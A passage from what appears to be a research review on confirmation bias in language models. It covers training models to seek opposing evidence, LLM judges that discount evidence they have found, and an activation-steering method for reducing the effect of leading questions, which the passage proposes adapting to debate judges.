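Jhaveri and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models on their own Think-in-Opposites tests to behave this way without the prompt. The trained models also did better at working out which objects activate a machine. The trained 8-billion-parameter model solved 60% of mathematics problems from AIME 2025 with up to five retries, compared with 33% for the original. The gain for the 32-billion-parameter model was not significant. Before each retry, the models were told that their answer was wrong, so they didn't have to find the opposing evidence themselves.

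The number game measures how a model selects evidence, not how it weighs it. The feedback is a plain yes or no, which leaves little room to reinterpret an unwelcome result. A judge that finds the right evidence can still discount it. In Xiao and Yu's experiments, MiniMax became less accurate even as it opened more opposing documents. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a judge had the evidence it needed after confirming every row of a database migration, but still marked the migration as failed. A second model that reviewed the case concluded that the judge had trusted the expert's warning too much.

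Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, change how the model processes a prompt instead of what it looks for. They aim to reduce the effect of leading questions, such as one that asks for evidence that a food additive is harmful. They find a direction associated with the slant by averaging the difference in the model's activations between paired prompts that differ only in stance. They then run several copies of the model, add a different multiple of that direction to each, and combine the outputs with weights that depend on the prompt. Kim and Torr report that this method reduced the effect of leading questions and matched or beat debate between several copies of a model, with much less computation.

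To apply the method to early leans, researchers could derive the direction by comparing debates that open with a speech for one side with debates that open with a speech for the other. However, the activations would also reflect the real evidence in those speeches, so cancelling the difference could make the judge ignore a good opening. Researchers would have to check that a strong first speech still moves the judge as far as it does in isolation, and that the ratings of later speeches no longer depend on which side the first speech favoured.
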